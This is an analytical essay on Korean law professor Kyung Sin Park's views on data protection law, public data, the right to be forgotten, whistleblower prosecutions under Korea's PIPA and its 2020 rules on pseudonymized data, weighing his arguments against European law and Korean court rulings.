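# Kyung Sin Park on data protection, pseudonymized data and the right to be forgotten

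## What Park thinks data protection law is for

Kyung Sin Park, who also writes as K.S. Park, is a professor at Korea University Law School and a co-founder of Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group. From 2011 to 2014 Park sat on the Korea Communications Standards Commission, the state body that regulates internet and broadcast content, and wrote many dissents there. Park's CV at UCI Law lists a good deal of privacy litigation. A 2012 suit won damages from a major web portal that had given a user's identity to the police without a warrant, and the big portals then stopped complying with such requests. A 2015 suit forced the three main telecoms companies to tell customers whether they had done the same. Park therefore supports privacy, but disputes how far a law that protects it should reach.

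Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. *Personal data* means any information about an identifiable living person, including information that is already public. The *data subject* is the person the data are about, and the *data controller* is the company, agency or person that decides how to use the data. The two statutes that matter most for Park's argument are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), in force since 2011. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) enforces the Korean act.

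### How the Korean law works

Under PIPA, a controller needs a legal ground to collect personal information. KLRI's *Personal Information Protection Act* (2011), a translation that includes the 2023 amendments, lists seven grounds in Article 15. The first is consent. A controller may also rely on a statutory duty, a public body's official work, a contract with the data subject, imminent danger to someone's life, body or property, or an urgent public safety or health need. It may rely on its own legitimate interest only where that interest is "manifestly superior" to the data subject's rights.

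A controller needs a separate justification to pass data to someone else or use them for a new purpose, though since 2020 the act has allowed uses reasonably related to the original purpose without new consent. The controller must collect only the minimum and may not refuse to serve a customer who declines to give more.

Data subjects can ask to see the data a controller holds about them, to have it corrected or erased, and to have its processing stopped. Park calls the right of inspection "absolute" in his 2025 slides, *Data Protection and data-related platform governance*. This is an overstatement, since KLRI's text allows limits on access around examinations and continuing audits, for instance. A data subject also cannot demand erasure where another statute specifies the data for collection, and a controller can refuse to stop processing if doing so would unfairly damage someone else's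 interests.

Most of the act does not apply to reporting by the press, missionary work by religious bodies, or the choice of candidates by political parties. The act does not apply at all to *anonymized data*, from which no one can reasonably identify a person any more. It has no equivalent exclusion for data that are already public.

The GDPR is similar in structure. It treats consent as one of several grounds for processing data and has a special regime for journalism and for academic, artistic and literary expression. Greenleaf (2026), in *Korea's PIPA*, still ranks PIPA as the toughest data privacy law in Asia. The National Assembly passed an amendment in February 2026 that took effect on 11 September. The law firm BKL says it mainly concerns privacy officers, certification, penalties and remedies. The maximum penalty was 3 percent of total revenue in the 2023 text and is now 10 percent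 for repeat violations and for breaches affecting ten million people or more, according to MLex's *South Korea's revised privacy rules take effect with tougher penalties* (2026).

### Data surveillance and the borrowed car

Park sets out the theory briefly in an essay, *‘One Owns Data about Oneself’, Myth?* (2015), and at full length in a law review article, *Data as Public Goods or Private Properties?* (2021). Park opens the article by arguing that transferring data to another person is speech, that collecting data is a way of learning and so engages the right to know, and that using old data for a new purpose is research. Since data protection law gives the data subject a say over all three, Park argues, it restricts expression from the outset and will keep conflicting with it.

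Some transfers of data are more clearly speech than others. A phone company that sells location records to a marketer is speaking only in a weak sense, and Park would let the law stop the sale. The claim about speech therefore requires the law to justify a restriction, but it cannot settle a case alone. The justification Park accepts then limits how far the law may go.

That reason comes from Alan Westin, an American scholar whose *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) introduced the idea of *data surveillance*. Ordinary surveillance takes information from people against their will, by a wiretap or a search. Westin saw that a collector could reach the same result by reusing data people had given freely, or passing it on, in ways they never agreed to. The collector then knows more about them than they meant to reveal. Park's example is a bookstore that keeps a list of what each customer buys. If the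 store sells the list to election campaigners, they can work out customers' politics and target them accordingly.

Under a contract rule, the store has to keep the list private only if it has promised the customer that it will. Most people would not think to ask for that promise, and a large company would have little reason to agree if they did. Westin proposed reversing this default by treating the data as if they were the customer's property.

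Park explains the reversal by comparing personal data to a borrowed car. If a friend borrows your car for a weekend of grocery shopping and you set no conditions, the friend still may not take it on a long trip out of town or lend it to someone else, and must return it when you ask and let you inspect it. The car is yours, so the friend needs your permission for anything beyond the errand. Data protection law treats the data controller like the friend. The controller needs new consent to use the data for a new purpose or to transfer it. The duty to return the car corresponds to erasure, and the duty to let you inspect it corresponds to access.

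In September 2022 the PIPC imposed surcharges of 69.2 billion won on Google and 30.8 billion won on Meta over how they collected data about people's activity on other companies' websites and apps. According to Park, Google had put the relevant setting behind a "more options" link with consent already selected. On a contract view, it would have been enough that those users had signed up, but PIPA required more. Park considers decisions like this one a good use of the law.

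This part of the theory has two difficulties, both based on material in Bambauer (2024), *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*. The first is that Park's history is too neat. Westin did propose a property right, in those words, but he also wrote that social order may require some disclosure without consent. Park describes the "fair information practices" as a property-based norm, but the 1973 American government report behind them expressly declined to give the individual a unilateral say. It used the term "mutuality" instead, on the ground that a record usually reflects a relationship in which both sides have an interest. This history still helps Park's conclusion, because it shows that the idea of owning personal data was contested from the start.

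The other, more serious difficulty is that weak bargaining power is an argument for some kind of protection, but does not show that a consent rule is better than a ban on, say, selling reading lists to campaigners. Bambauer argues that a property rule works well when owners know the best use of what they own and can bargain over it easily. People who cannot negotiate with Google are also badly placed to judge what they are agreeing to on a consent form. Bambauer would therefore give up consent as the general rule and have courts, legislators or regulators decide which uses are harmful. Park keeps the consent rule for data that people disclose in confidence.

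### Where ownership runs out

The rest of Park's position depends on the idea that if ownership exists to correct an unequal bargain, it is unnecessary where there was no bargain. In the standard case, a person has kept some fact private and then gives it to a company or an agency, and the property rule protects the person when they hand it over. Park argues that no such handover occurs with publicly available data, and that "it is not surveillance to acquire data that everyone knows." The law should therefore leave alone what people have published voluntarily and without conditions, and also what a statute has lawfully required to be made public, such as a shareholder's details in a company's public notices.

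The usual example is the sentence "K.S. Park is a professor", which Park has told many people. If Park owned that fact, students would need permission to repeat it.

Park adds several reasons why data make poor property. Data come from someone's perception of something. A poem about a person, for example, has an author as well as a subject, and it is not obvious that the subject should control it. We also create much personal data, most clearly names, in order to spread them. Many facts about one person are also facts about someone else. A person cannot be a professor without students, and "X hit Y" is as much Y's personal data as X's. Joint ownership would not help, because every co-owner would need the consent of all the others. Park also argues that owning a thing means being able to give it away, so ownership exists partly to help things circulate.

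The example of violence is the best of these, but it can also be used against Park's argument. Park has in mind a victim who wants to speak and an offender who wants silence, but some victims want silence too. If the sentence belongs to Y as much as to X, Y has some claim against a stranger who spreads it. An exception for everything lawfully public would remove Y's claim as well as X's.

The professor example, on the other hand, is too easy. PIPA binds those who process data to operate an organised, searchable file as part of their work, so it doesn't cover students who mention their teacher's job over lunch. Park has a better version, in which someone runs an educational website and wants to post information about K.S. Park. That person may well be a controller, but consent is only one of the seven grounds for processing, and they could argue that their legitimate interest plainly outweighs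 a professor's wish not to appear on the site. The borrowed car example has no equivalent, because a friend cannot keep your car by showing a stronger interest in using it.

Park knows about these exceptions but thinks they are inadequate. They work case by case, so anyone who wants to share a true public fact must guess whether a regulator will later approve. Park also objects to requiring ordinary speakers to show a "public interest" at all, because that duty suits broadcasters with a state-granted monopoly and because people cannot say whether information is of interest to them before they have seen it. On this point, Park differs from existing law mostly over who should bear the risk of a wrong guess.

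### Do other countries already agree?

Park argues that several legislatures have already accepted the exception. In 2015, Park named Australia, Canada, Singapore, India and Belgium. The 2021 article omits India and adds Taiwan and pre-GDPR Germany. The 2025 slides list Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and pre-GDPR Germany.

The European entries are out of date. The GDPR has applied in both Belgium and Germany since 2018, and it covers public data. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already held that the earlier directive did too, in its *Google Spain* ruling on search results. In 2015 the same court struck down the "safe harbor" arrangement between the EU and the United States, which Park also cites because it left public data out. India has moved closer to Park's position. Its 2023 data protection statute excludes data that people have made public themselves or that the law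 required someone to publish, which is very nearly Park's own definition.

Elsewhere the exception looks narrower than the principle. The Canadian provision Park cites covers only publicly available information specified by regulation, so a fact does not qualify merely because anyone can find it. There is real support outside Europe for treating public data differently, but it falls short of the "transnational principle" that Park claims to find, and the largest single body of data protection law now takes the opposite approach.

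### The case for protecting public facts

European law takes the opposite view, for a reason the West German Constitutional Court gave in 1983, when it struck down a law that let agencies share census answers without the respondents' consent. The court derived from the constitution a right of *informational self-determination*, meaning that individuals decide in principle on the disclosure and use of their personal data, subject only to an overriding public interest. In the passage Park quotes, the court is concerned that people who cannot tell what others know about them will lose the freedom to act as they choose. That concern has little to do with bargaining power. On the court's view, it remains after a fact becomes public and may well grow.

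Park replies that the right was always meant to be subject to balancing. A court should be able to name the interest at stake, such as privacy or reputation, before it suppresses a true statement. If the fact is neither confidential nor defamatory, Park sees nothing to weigh except the person's wish that others not know it. Asking a court to name the interest is fair, but it doesn't refute the German idea that the loss of control is an injury in itself.

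Courts considered this question in the *Satamedia* litigation, where the facts favored Park's position. Finnish law makes individuals' tax information public. Two linked companies published it in bulk and offered it by text message, and the data protection authorities tried to stop them. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that the EU directive still applied to data that were already public, because a general exception for published information would make the law much less effective. But it read the exemption for journalism broadly and left the Finnish courts to apply it. They allowed a ban on the mass publication, and in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban did not violate the right to free expression.

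Park calls these two decisions conflicting and takes them as proof that nobody can define a "journalistic purpose". The courts do disagree about journalism, but both treated lawfully public tax data as still deserving protection, which is the question that matters for Park's exception. The case also exposes a gap in the bargaining argument, because taxpayers did disclose their data, on extremely unequal terms, to a state that gave them no choice. If everyone should be free to use the information afterwards, that must be because the legislature decided the public ought to have it, and it may not have had a searchable database of everyone's income in mind.

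The hardest objection is that facts that each reveal little can reveal a great deal once someone compiles them. A person's employer, street, running club and place of worship may all be on public pages, and a stranger who puts them together knows where to find that person on a given morning. By Westin's definition this looks like data surveillance, since the stranger learns more than the person meant to give away. But because no single item was private, Park's exception would seem to allow the compilation.

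Park acknowledges that disputes over profiling, search engines and reputation platforms could "implode" the proposal. Part of Park's answer is to avoid defining "public" too loosely. American courts long held that people lose their expectation of privacy in whatever they share with a third party, such as the numbers they dial through a phone company. Under that test, everything a customer gives a company would be public, and data protection law would have nothing left to protect. Park rejects the test and welcomes three US Supreme Court rulings that moved away from it. In *Jones*, the police had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days; in *Riley*, they had searched an arrested person's phone; and in *Carpenter*, the court required a warrant for phone location records. Park concludes from these rulings that publicness comes in degrees, and that all personal data keep a residual privacy interest unless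 they are "completely publicly available".

That helps with phone records but not with the compiler, whose sources are all public. *Jones* is also an awkward case for Park to praise, because anyone on the street could have seen the car, and the accumulated record of its movements troubled the justices. Park could answer that nobody had *published* those movements, whereas anyone can read a web page, but does not make that argument. The essays, article and slides offer no rule for when compiling public facts becomes surveillance. Park's principle is persuasive for a single true statement that one person makes about another, but much less so for a company that assembles millions of such statements into profiles.

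### Data socialism

Park's positive proposal goes beyond public data. In *Data Socialism* (2018), Park defines the term as sharing data "as much as possible for the maximum benefit of society". In the 2021 article, Park compares data to scenery, sunlight and air, and imagines a commons replacing the closed stores of data that agencies and companies now keep.

In practice this would mean exempting whole categories of data, so that nobody had to prove a public interest each time. The categories would include publicly available data, databases of court decisions, and the records of agencies that take action against citizens. The article also builds on the GDPR's exemption for scientific research, through which European law already loosens the data subject's control over private data when the purpose is communal. The 2018 essay gives a further reason, which is that only a few companies hold enough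 data to train AI.

The economic argument is that shared data loses its value if everyone withdraws from it, the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a shared resource. Each patient who takes a record out of a research database avoids a small risk of exposure and still benefits from studies of other people's records, until too few are left to study. Park takes this argument from the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz and adds evidence from a survey of outpatients at a university hospital in northern Germany. Of the 503 who responded, 93 percent would give broad consent to secondary use of their data, and 76 percent approved of dropping the consent requirement for such use. The respondents were patients considering medical research, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would feel if a retailer or an advertiser had the same freedom.

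Park says data socialism is "not necessarily" opposed to data protection law and can improve on it. Park calls individual ownership of data "libertarian", meaning that it sacrifices too much of the common good to individual liberty, and chose the opposite label, with its bad connotations, as a deliberate provocation to draw attention to that. The label fits oddly with the rest of the theory, because elsewhere in the same article Park makes a strongly liberal argument, attacking "collectivistic" ideas of the public interest and defending each person's freedom to speak without serving one.

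It is also unclear how socialist the proposal is. An exception to the consent rule allows a company to use or share the data it holds, but doesn't oblige it to share any. Park mentions an Indian plan to compel companies to share non-personal data, and a proposal by medical journal editors to make authors release the data behind clinical trials, but doesn't set out a similar duty for personal data. Nor would a new exception in PIPA open the archive of court judgments by itself, because Korean courts release judgments only after a costly anonymization of each one, and the provisions Park cites for this are in the civil and criminal procedure acts.

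Park also doesn't say who would run the commons. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) starts from a similar complaint, that individual property rights in data prevent uses a welfare state may need, but concludes that people should get collective, democratic representation in decisions about data. Park's proposal gives people access to the data but no particular say in how others use them.

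## The right to be forgotten as a restriction on speech

Park's exception for publicly available data matters most when people try to suppress true information about themselves. According to Open Net's summary of a conference session, Park defined the *right to be forgotten* as any rule that lets people suppress true and otherwise lawful information about themselves. Such a rule may work by *delisting*, which removes a page from search results for a person's name but leaves it online. It may also work by taking down the page or by imposing civil or criminal liability on the speaker.

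Most people use the term more narrowly than Park does. ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation in London, explains in *The "Right to be Forgotten"* (2016) that it usually refers to delisting, and sometimes to demands that a website erase something. Park's definition also covers laws that punish people for repeating a true fact, even one they learned yesterday. This lets Park argue that South Korea had a right to be forgotten before Europe did. But delisting leaves the page online and its author unpunished, while a prosecution may send the author to prison, so an argument against one may have little force against the other.

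Open Net has debated which services the European ruling on delisting covers. In a mailing-list post, *Concerns with GDPR over risk of censorship and conflict with Manila Principles*, Park (writing as kyungsinpark, 2015) reported that one director thought the ruling applied only to search engines, which index the web in advance, and not to sites that merely host other people's posts.

### The Google Spain ruling

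In January and March 1998 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* carried two notices of a real-estate auction connected with the recovery of social security debts. Both named Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name still brought up the pages in March 2010, when Costeja complained to the Spanish data protection agency that the matter had been settled for years. The agency rejected the complaint against the newspaper, because the labour ministry had ordered the notices to attract as many bidders as possible, but upheld the complaint against Google. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in May 2014. Open Net has described the auction as 12 years old, while Park has described it as 16 years old. The notices were 12 years old when Costeja complained and 16 when the court ruled.

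In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is a data controller in its own right. If a person asks, it must remove a link from the results of a search for their name when the information is inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive for the purposes of the search engine's processing. This applies even if the page is true and lawful, and the person need not show that the link harms them. Their rights override "as a rule" both the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page through their name, unless a particular reason, such as the person's role in public life, makes the public's interest stronger.

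Park objects that the court never said which of Costeja's interests were harmed. The auction notice was true, so it did not defame anyone, and it had appeared in a newspaper, so it was not private. The remaining question is relevance, which Park says nobody can judge without knowing the purpose of the search. The notice may reveal little about Costeja's current finances, but it could interest a researcher studying the economic conditions of Spain's legal professions.

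But the court did describe an injury. It said a name search gives any internet user a "structured overview" of a person, compiled from pages that would otherwise be very hard to connect. Park may not accept that this is an injury, but answering the court would require a rule about compiling public facts, which Park's theory lacks. Under European law, as in Park's view, relevance depends on purpose. They differ on whose purpose counts, the search engine's or that of each person who searches for the name.

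Park adds that Costeja would have wanted the auction widely advertised, since a better price would have paid off more of the debt. This is a good reason to treat the 1998 notice as close to voluntary, but it does little to justify keeping the notice attached to Costeja's name in 2014, when the auction was long over.

### Who loses when a link disappears

Open Net set out its wider case against the right to be forgotten in *Opposing RTBF* (2016), after the Korean government announced plans for a guideline on it. In one example, a ferry operator will call its old overloading violations irrelevant, but parents will disagree, especially since the *Sewol* ferry disaster of 2014, which killed hundreds of people, most of them schoolchildren. In another, Open Net argues that the need of children in the Philippines to find the Korean fathers who left them can easily outweigh the fathers' wish to be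 forgotten and protect their current families.

The ferry operator would probably lose under the European test, because passenger safety is clearly a matter of public interest. The fathers are a harder case, because they are private people and the general public has no great interest in where they are. The CJEU said the balance should take account of internet users who might want the information, so a regulator could side with a child. But the father makes his request to the search engine, and the child may never learn of it.

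Open Net also thinks that an exception for the "public interest" does not solve the problem, because it reflects what the majority finds interesting, while free speech is supposed to protect people with unusual interests as well. Its example is again the obscure researcher studying Spanish lawyers. This is not a very good example, because delisting affects only searches for a name, and someone studying the finances of a whole profession could search for auction notices instead. ARTICLE 19 points out that a name search is sometimes the only effective way to find a page. This is true for a child who knows a father's name and little else, so the fathers are a much better example for Open Net than the researcher.

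In the same statement, Open Net argues that delisting worsens inequality because rich people, unlike poor people, can pay others to find pages that no longer appear in a search. It adds that if search becomes less reliable, people will rely more on offline reputation, which money can buy. Open Net offers no evidence of how often either happens. Delisting can also help people with little power. Costeja's own problem was an old debt. Defenders of the right say, in ARTICLE 19's summary, that someone can lose a job or a loan because of old information, and a person with few other options suffers more from that.

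At the conference session, Park challenged the slogan that "you don't have to know everything". Park compared the internet to a huge number of separate rooms, rather than a stadium where facts are announced. People learn what is in a room only if they type in the name and then click on the link, so a page about someone reaches far fewer people than could open it.

This is a fair description of the internet, but the people who open that door include employers, landlords and lenders, whose opinion may matter more to someone than that of a whole stadium. The description is also hard to reconcile with Open Net's other claim, that what nobody can find by searching "may as well be non-existent". If removing a link from a name search can make a fact disappear in practice, leaving it there must have a considerable effect on the person it concerns. The court made a similar point when it held that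 inclusion in the results can interfere with privacy more seriously than the original page does.

Finally, Open Net argues that people should fight discrimination instead of information. It holds that a society has not learned tolerance if it is tolerant only because the law hides past wrongs from it. That may be true, but discrimination is very hard to prove when an employer can drop an applicant after a quick search without telling anyone why. Many countries already treat some old convictions as spent for similar reasons.

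### Positions between Park and the court

Some of the court's supporters want to go further. The legal scholar David Erdos, in *Response to Guidelines 5/2019*, told European regulators in February 2020 that the right should extend beyond name searches. A search by photograph or job title can do similar damage. So can a search that combines the name of a small hamlet with a phrase such as "convicted child sex offender", if it brings up a false accusation against a resident. Erdos also wants search engines to block repeat uploads of images such as revenge pornography once they know about them, but he accepts that free expression limits all of these duties.

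Another part of Erdos's submission supports Park's side more. It discusses a later CJEU case about old criminal proceedings, in which the court held that even where a link may stay, the search engine must arrange the results to reflect the person's current legal position, with the up-to-date page first. Erdos recommends considering a milder step of this kind before stopping the processing altogether. Such a step corrects a misleading impression without hiding anything. It might have satisfied Costeja, who complained that the debt proceedings were long over, provided that some page online recorded that they had ended.

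ARTICLE 19 does not support a right to be forgotten and says people should use existing privacy and defamation law instead. If a country adopts one anyway, ARTICLE 19 wants it limited to private individuals and search engines, and wants courts or independent bodies to make the decisions. They would weigh seven factors, including whether the information is private, whether it belongs to the public record and whether the applicant has shown substantial harm.

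In *Understanding the "Right to be Forgotten" Globally* (2016), the digital rights group Access Now supports a right to erase the data a service holds about a user who leaves, but "cannot support" delisting. Its fallback conditions for delisting would exclude public records altogether and require a court to interpret the standard. Costeja would probably have lost under these conditions, because a ministry had ordered the notices published, and he would have struggled under ARTICLE 19's test, which requires evidence of harm. Both groups therefore come close to Park's position on the facts of the case. However, ARTICLE 19 would let someone delist private information that should never have become public, a use of the right it finds fairly uncontroversial.

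### The Korean guideline of 2016

The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) had not finished the plan that Open Net attacked in March 2016. Kwon (2016), in *KCC to protect Internet users' 'right to be forgotten'*, reported that the commission intended to let people ask websites to remove lawful information. Press articles, research papers and material in the public interest would be exempt. The commission had not yet decided whether people could have posts that others wrote about them deleted.

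The guideline it issued on 29 April did not go that far. According to a legal update on Mondaq, it covers posts that people wrote themselves and can no longer delete, for instance because they have lost the account details or the site has suspended its service. Applicants must give the address of the post, prove that they wrote it and explain why they want it blocked. The website can refuse if another law requires it to keep the post or the post is significantly relevant to the public interest. The guideline is not binding. It is also addressed to foreign companies that offer services in Korean.

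Most of Open Net's examples therefore do not apply to the final version. A ferry operator's violations would appear in official records or news reports, and an abandoned child is unlikely to be looking for something the father posted himself. The objection about minority interests is still partly valid. A third party can challenge a removal only by claiming to be the real author, so someone who only wants to read the post cannot object.

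Access Now describes the case of the rapper MC Mong, who asked on a question-and-answer site in 2005 whether losing a certain number of teeth would lead to exemption from military service. People found the question later, when the rapper was trying to avoid serving. The site did not let users delete answered questions. Although MC Mong wrote the post, it had become evidence about a matter of public concern, and a website operator asked to delete it would have to recognize this and refuse.

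Open Net's constitutional argument also still holds. Open Net argues that only a statute can restrict a basic right, and that Korean companies tend to treat official advice as an order. Access Now likewise criticised the guideline for having no basis in law. Since 2023 the PIPC has offered an "eraser" service that helps young people remove posts they made as minors, which again concerns a person's own words.

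The guideline could be narrow because Korean law already let people request the removal of others' posts that damaged their reputation. Open Net's examples fit that older law much better than they fit the guideline.

### When a true statement is a crime

Korean criminal law also punishes defamation by true statements, unless they were made solely in the public interest. According to Park, this law hampered the #MeToo movement because women could be prosecuted for accurately describing what men had done to them. Park sees any public-interest test for true, non-confidential speech as censorship.

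This is a much stronger case than Costeja's because the speaker is talking about her own life, the person who wants her silent may be the one who did wrong, and the penalty is criminal. Calling the offence a right to be forgotten adds little to the argument. Access Now, which also opposes delisting, insists that no country should base such a right on defamation law, because it sees that as a separate and worse danger.

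The best defence of the offence is that some true statements, for example about a person's illness or sexuality, do lasting harm and benefit nobody. Park could reply that these facts are confidential, and that a privacy law could protect them without restricting other true statements. The Constitutional Court upheld the offence by five votes to four in February 2021, but the dissenters took a similar view and would have struck it down for true facts that are not private secrets. ARTICLE 19 had called for repeal in 2018, and in November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung told the justice ministry to consider repeal.

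### Article 59 and the whistleblowers

Park's other Korean example is PIPA itself. In a November 2025 talk reported by Open Net (2025), Park said that senior officials use the act to criminalise journalists and whistleblowers who name them without consent. Park said this happens because PIPA does not accept "legitimate interest" or "public interest" as grounds for processing data, and because Article 59 makes all transfers of data a crime without mentioning the lawful grounds.

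Park's claim about legitimate interest is out of date. Legitimate interest is one of the seven grounds in Article 15 of PIPA. Article 17, which governs passing data to others, omitted this ground until the 2023 amendment, so the claim was once correct for the transfers that matter most for speech. The amendment allows such transfers within the purpose for which the controller collected the data. Park's claim about public interest is more accurate. The PIPA grounds that serve the public are for official work and emergencies, and an ordinary citizen could not use them to expose corruption. The GDPR's public-interest ground is also limited, because it covers tasks that have a basis in law.

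Park has found a gap in the act's protection for journalists. The press exemption in Article 58 frees them from only certain chapters, and Article 59 is not in any of those chapters.

Article 59, however, does not cover all transfers. It mainly forbids people who handle personal data from obtaining it by deceit, disclosing what they learned through their work, or using or damaging it without authority. In *2023도5226* (2025), decided in July, the Supreme Court of Korea held that an earlier version of the article binds only those who process data in the course of their work. Someone who names an official in a casual post is therefore unlikely to be covered. The ruling does little to protect whistleblowers, who usually learn what they report through their work.

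One of them was a manager at a farm cooperative in Naju, who left in January 2014 and reported its head to the police that August. The manager attached CCTV footage, flower delivery records and bank slips to the complaint, and prosecutors charged the manager with leaking personal data. The Supreme Court of Korea overturned the ruling against the manager in *2023도17590* (2025), almost eleven years after the complaint. The case had already been before the court once, in 2022.

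Open Net supported the defence in a similar case. A Mr. Kim had reported a colleague to the police for claiming false overtime. On the standard complaint form, he entered the colleague's name, resident registration number, address and phone number, all taken from internal company documents. Open Net's *Regrettable Court Ruling that Filing a Police Complaint Violates Personal Information Protection* (2024) says Kim was fined one million won under Article 19, which restricts the use of data received from a controller, rather than Article 59. The trial court reasoned that a name and workplace would have been enough to identify the colleague. Open Net found it absurd that the police could lawfully ask for the information while Kim broke the law by supplying it.

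On 28 August 2025, in decision 2025Do6239, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Open Net (2025) reports that the Court relied on Article 20 of the Criminal Act, which excuses "socially acceptable" conduct. Courts must consider how the person obtained the data, why they used it, whether they submitted only what was necessary and whether they could have anonymized it. They must also consider how sensitive the data was, how much harm it might do and what alternatives the person had. Kim had obtained the data lawfully and had given the police only what they needed, with no realistic risk of misuse.

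Open Net's headline that submitting personal information in complaints "does not violate PIPA" slightly overstates the ruling, because the court excused what Kim did based on the facts. The distinction is clearer in a later case, where a lawyer had used bank and income records from one lawsuit as evidence in a closely related one. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *대법원 2026. 2. 26. 선고 2025도13141 판결*, explains that this breached Article 59, but that Article 20 could still excuse it.

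The Supreme Court of Korea has fairly consistently sided with people who used personal information in evidence and complaints. In *2025다209756* (2025), it set aside a ruling that a lawyer had acted unlawfully by filing a photograph of a contract showing someone's personal details. It also sided with the head of an apartment residents' body who had given a court 584 resident cards, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Submitting Personal Information Without Consent During Trial... Supreme Court Rules "Justifiable Act"*. The blog Korean Law Demystified! reports in *Supreme Court* (2026) that the court applied the same approach in May 2026 to a kindergarten director who had sued a parent for defamation, using the name and address from the child's admission papers.

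These rulings greatly weaken Park's warning as it applies to people who go to the police or to court. They offer much less protection to journalists, because in every case the data went to an authority rather than the public. Open Net's account of Park's talk gives no example of a journalist charged under Article 59, so it is hard to know how common such charges are. An excuse that a court grants after years of trials will not reassure many people who are deciding whether to speak.

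Open Net proposes amending PIPA to expressly permit processing in the public interest, with more room for journalism and whistleblowing. This would help people like Kim, but they would still have to pass the kind of public-interest test that Park considers a form of censorship.

### Court judgments and refused requests

Park's November 2025 talk also covered records that the state keeps from the public to protect the people named in them. Reading a judgment in the Korean courts' database costs 1,000 won, about 70 US cents, each time. Park says people pay hundreds of dollars in search of a single precedent, which would mean opening several hundred judgments. The Supreme Court says the fee helps cover the cost of anonymization. It has not accepted AI tools that could anonymize judgments almost for free, because they make mistakes.

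Park calls this over-protective, which seems right for most commercial disputes. A missed name matters far more in a rape case, and nobody can undo it once the judgment has spread. The courts could use software for ordinary cases and keep human checks for sensitive ones. They already publish some Supreme Court decisions online for free, with labels such as "Defendant 1" in place of the parties' names.

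Park also said that Korean agencies refuse 30 percent of freedom of information requests on data protection grounds. The figure is more plausible as the share of refusals where the agency gives personal information as the reason. It cannot be the share of all requests, because agencies refuse well under a tenth of them outright, according to the government's annual figures.

Park argues that PIPA allows any disclosure another statute permits, and that the information disclosure act is such a statute. This argument has some support in *2024도8121* (2025), where the Supreme Court of Korea noted that the disclosure act exists to guarantee the public's right to know, and that special provisions in other laws take precedence over PIPA. But the disclosure act has its own exception for personal information whose release could invade someone's privacy, so an agency can refuse a request without relying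 on PIPA. Park's complaint that officials withhold records merely because the records identify someone is therefore mostly about how officials interpret that exception. In many cases they could black out the name and release the rest.

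## Pseudonymized data and the rights people lose over it

Taking the names out of records can also open the records to researchers. *Pseudonymized data* are personal data altered so that no one can identify a person without additional, separately kept information, such as a key. A hospital might replace each patient's name with a code and lock away the list that matches codes to names. A researcher can still follow patient 4071 from one visit to the next. The records remain personal data because whoever has the list can link them back to the patients, which lawyers call *re-identification*.

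In February 2020 the National Assembly amended PIPA so that companies and agencies could use pseudonymized data without consent. Park supports that aim but objects to how many of their rights over the data people lose in return.

### What the amendments did

Article 28-2 allows a controller to process pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. The controller may also share the data for those purposes if it leaves out anything that could identify a person. Article 28-3 covers combining datasets held by different controllers.

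Article 28-5 forbids anyone who uses data under those two articles from processing them to identify someone. If the processing accidentally reveals a person's identity, the controller must stop it and destroy the information. The article makes no exception, even when people ask the controller to find their own records.

Article 28-7 removes most of the data subject's rights over the same data. In KLRI's translation of the 2023 text, people cannot see the data, stop its processing, or have it corrected, erased or sent elsewhere. The controller does not have to tell people where it got the data or how it has used the data, or notify them of a leak.

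The original version of Article 28-7 covered all pseudonymized data, whatever the controller was doing with them, and lifted the duty to destroy data that the controller no longer needed. In March 2023 the National Assembly restored that duty and limited the article to data processed under Articles 28-2 and 28-3.

The GDPR, which Korea took as its model, is more cautious. Article 89 lets EU or national law limit the rights of access, correction, restriction and objection when someone uses data for research or statistics. But the law may limit a right only when necessary, and only to the extent that the right would probably prevent or seriously impair the work.

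Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot tell whose data it has does not have to collect more information just to answer requests, and it can decline requests for access, correction or erasure. Those rights return if the person supplies something that makes identification possible, such as the code on a hospital form. Article 11 does not list the right to object among the rights it suspends.

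Under the GDPR, a controller cannot refuse a request just because the data is pseudonymized. It has to point to harm to the research or show that it cannot identify the person, whereas PIPA requires neither.

### The telephone company

Park accepts that researchers may use private data without consent, which fits the idea of data socialism. In the 2021 article, Park approves of the GDPR's rule that research is compatible with whatever purpose the controller originally had for the data.

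Open Net's *PIPA's misguided derogation on pseudonymized data puts privacy at risk* (2020) makes a narrower objection. Under the 2020 text, people lost their rights as soon as a controller pseudonymized their data, even if the controller had no research in mind. A cancer study may require limiting the right of access, but the 2020 text took that right away based only on how the data was stored.

Open Net's example is a telephone company that replaces every customer's name with a code and leaves the keys with a third party. A customer asks to see her call records, correct her address and erase some old location data. The company replies that it holds only pseudonymized data, so Article 28-7 exempts it from all three requests. The company has done no research, and it could presumably get the keys back at any time.

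The example is a little unrealistic, because a telephone company has to know whom to bill. It works better for old records, or for copies the company keeps for analysis. More importantly, the 2023 amendment fixed the problem. Article 28-7 no longer covers a company that merely stores coded records, because storage is not statistics, research or public-interest archiving, so the company would have to answer the customer. Open Net was describing the older text when it complained in 2025 that people's rights still depend on "whether the data is pseudonymized or not".

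However, the amendment did not require companies to show that their research needs an exemption from these rights. Once a company's purpose counts as research, people lose the rights, even if answering a request would take a minute and not harm the study. The company also decides, at least at first, whether its purpose counts as research.

### Three demands, and one that failed

One of Open Net's three demands in April 2020 was to confine Article 28-7 to statistics, research and archiving, and the 2023 amendment did that. Open Net now also asks that people lose a right only if exercising it would hamper the research.

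Open Net also wanted safeguards for combining two databases, such as a bank's and a telephone company's. It demanded that one body hold the re-identification keys and another hold the rest of the information throughout the process, because an organisation with both could see whose records it was joining. On 1 September 2020, the PIPC issued a rule on combining data, which Open Net accepted as a positive answer.

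Open Net also demanded, without success, that "scientific research" require publication. Article 2 of PIPA, in KLRI's text, defines scientific research as research that applies scientific methods, and its examples include technological development and privately funded research. A retailer that tests recommendation software on coded purchase records can plausibly claim to be doing research, and it need not publish its findings.

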